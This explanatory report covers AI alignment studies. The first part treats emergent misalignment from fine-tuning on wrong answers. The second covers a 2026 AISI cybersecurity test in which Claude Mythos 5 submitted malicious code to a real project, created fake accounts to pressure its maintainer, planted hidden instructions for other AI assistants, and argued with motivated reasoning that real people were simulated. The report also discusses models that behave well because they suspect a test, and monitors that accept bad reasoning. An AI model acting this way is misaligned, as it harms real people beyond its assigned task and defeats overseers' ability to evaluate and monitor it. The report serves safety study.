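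Each model answered 44 prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A response counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on wrong answers gave misaligned responses, while those trained on correct answers behaved normally. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones.

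To make the helpful-only version, OpenAI removed safety-related prompts and refusals from the post-training data and then rewarded the model for answering every request. Before SFT on wrong answers, 7% of its responses counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas such as advice to vulnerable users. Afterwards, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the safety-trained model did. Wang and colleagues concluded that safety training made no meaningful difference in this experiment.

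The helpful-only model had never learned to refuse, yet it started with a low score and showed no general malice. Its decent conduct must have come from something else, presumably pretraining and thousands of examples of a helpful assistant. So refusal training neither created that conduct nor protected it. Developers cannot use refusal counts to tell whether a model will behave well in general.

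The result was different with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained o3-mini and a helpful-only version of it with a judge that rewarded incorrect answers. Both became misaligned, but the helpful-only version became substantially more so. The researchers hypothesise that a safety-trained model rarely writes harmful text for reinforcement learning to reinforce, whereas in SFT the training examples supply that text. The result suggests that safety training can offer some protection during later training, depending on the method, although the helpful-only o3-mini still refused some requests.

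The team also looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity, using a sparse autoencoder to break it into millions of separate features. They then searched for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, and found one that corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This suggests that the fine-tuning strengthened a general character the model had already learned, which would explain why bad advice about cars affected answers about money.

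It would also explain why the damage was easy to repair. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the measured misalignment. However, the test prompts were short chats, so the repair may not extend to other kinds of task.

### Claude Mythos 5 in a test with internet access

An agent's actions can differ from its answers even without harmful fine-tuning. The open-weight agents that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety because they acted too quickly. A more serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

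The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. AISI tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do, according to its *Incident Report*. After its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

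In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise.

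Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether a factual mistake could explain the attack. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier part of a model's work with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With each version of the summary, they let the model continue the task while another program simulated the internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

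With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack. This explicit prohibition worked much better than information about the harm, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

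The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training. Their suggestion would fit what Kutasov and colleagues found in earlier Claude models, whose safety data consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. It would also fit Lindsey's view that such training often generalises poorly.

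### Reasons that fit the task

The models' reasoning offered little protection. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When such reasoning appeared, a statement that the target was simulated often followed.

Mythos 5 gave many poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's.

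The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model finish its task. A lack of ability is an unlikely cause, because random errors should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments. But the evidence comes from the models' own text, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

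Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Its investigation of a separate incident had found that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating targets as simulated.

### Newer models and suspicion of tests

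AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
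| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might carry it out. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as harmful or outside the task.

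The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. If a newer model behaves well because it suspects a test, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

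Suspicion can also bias a result in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed that nobody could be hurt, in which case its 32% figure overstates the danger. AISI points out that the attacks were still outside the model's assigned task. The July incident is another reason not to dismiss such results, because Mythos 5 described real targets as simulated.

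### Safeguards outside the model

Developers supplement training with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes alignment as one of three safeguards, alongside monitoring to detect dangerous behaviour and security measures to limit what a model can reach. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened these measures. Its monitoring begins with detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token, and adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers.

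A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a bad argument for a harmful action. Järviniemi and colleagues say that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own incident for this reason. Limits on access do not depend on the model's explanations. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.
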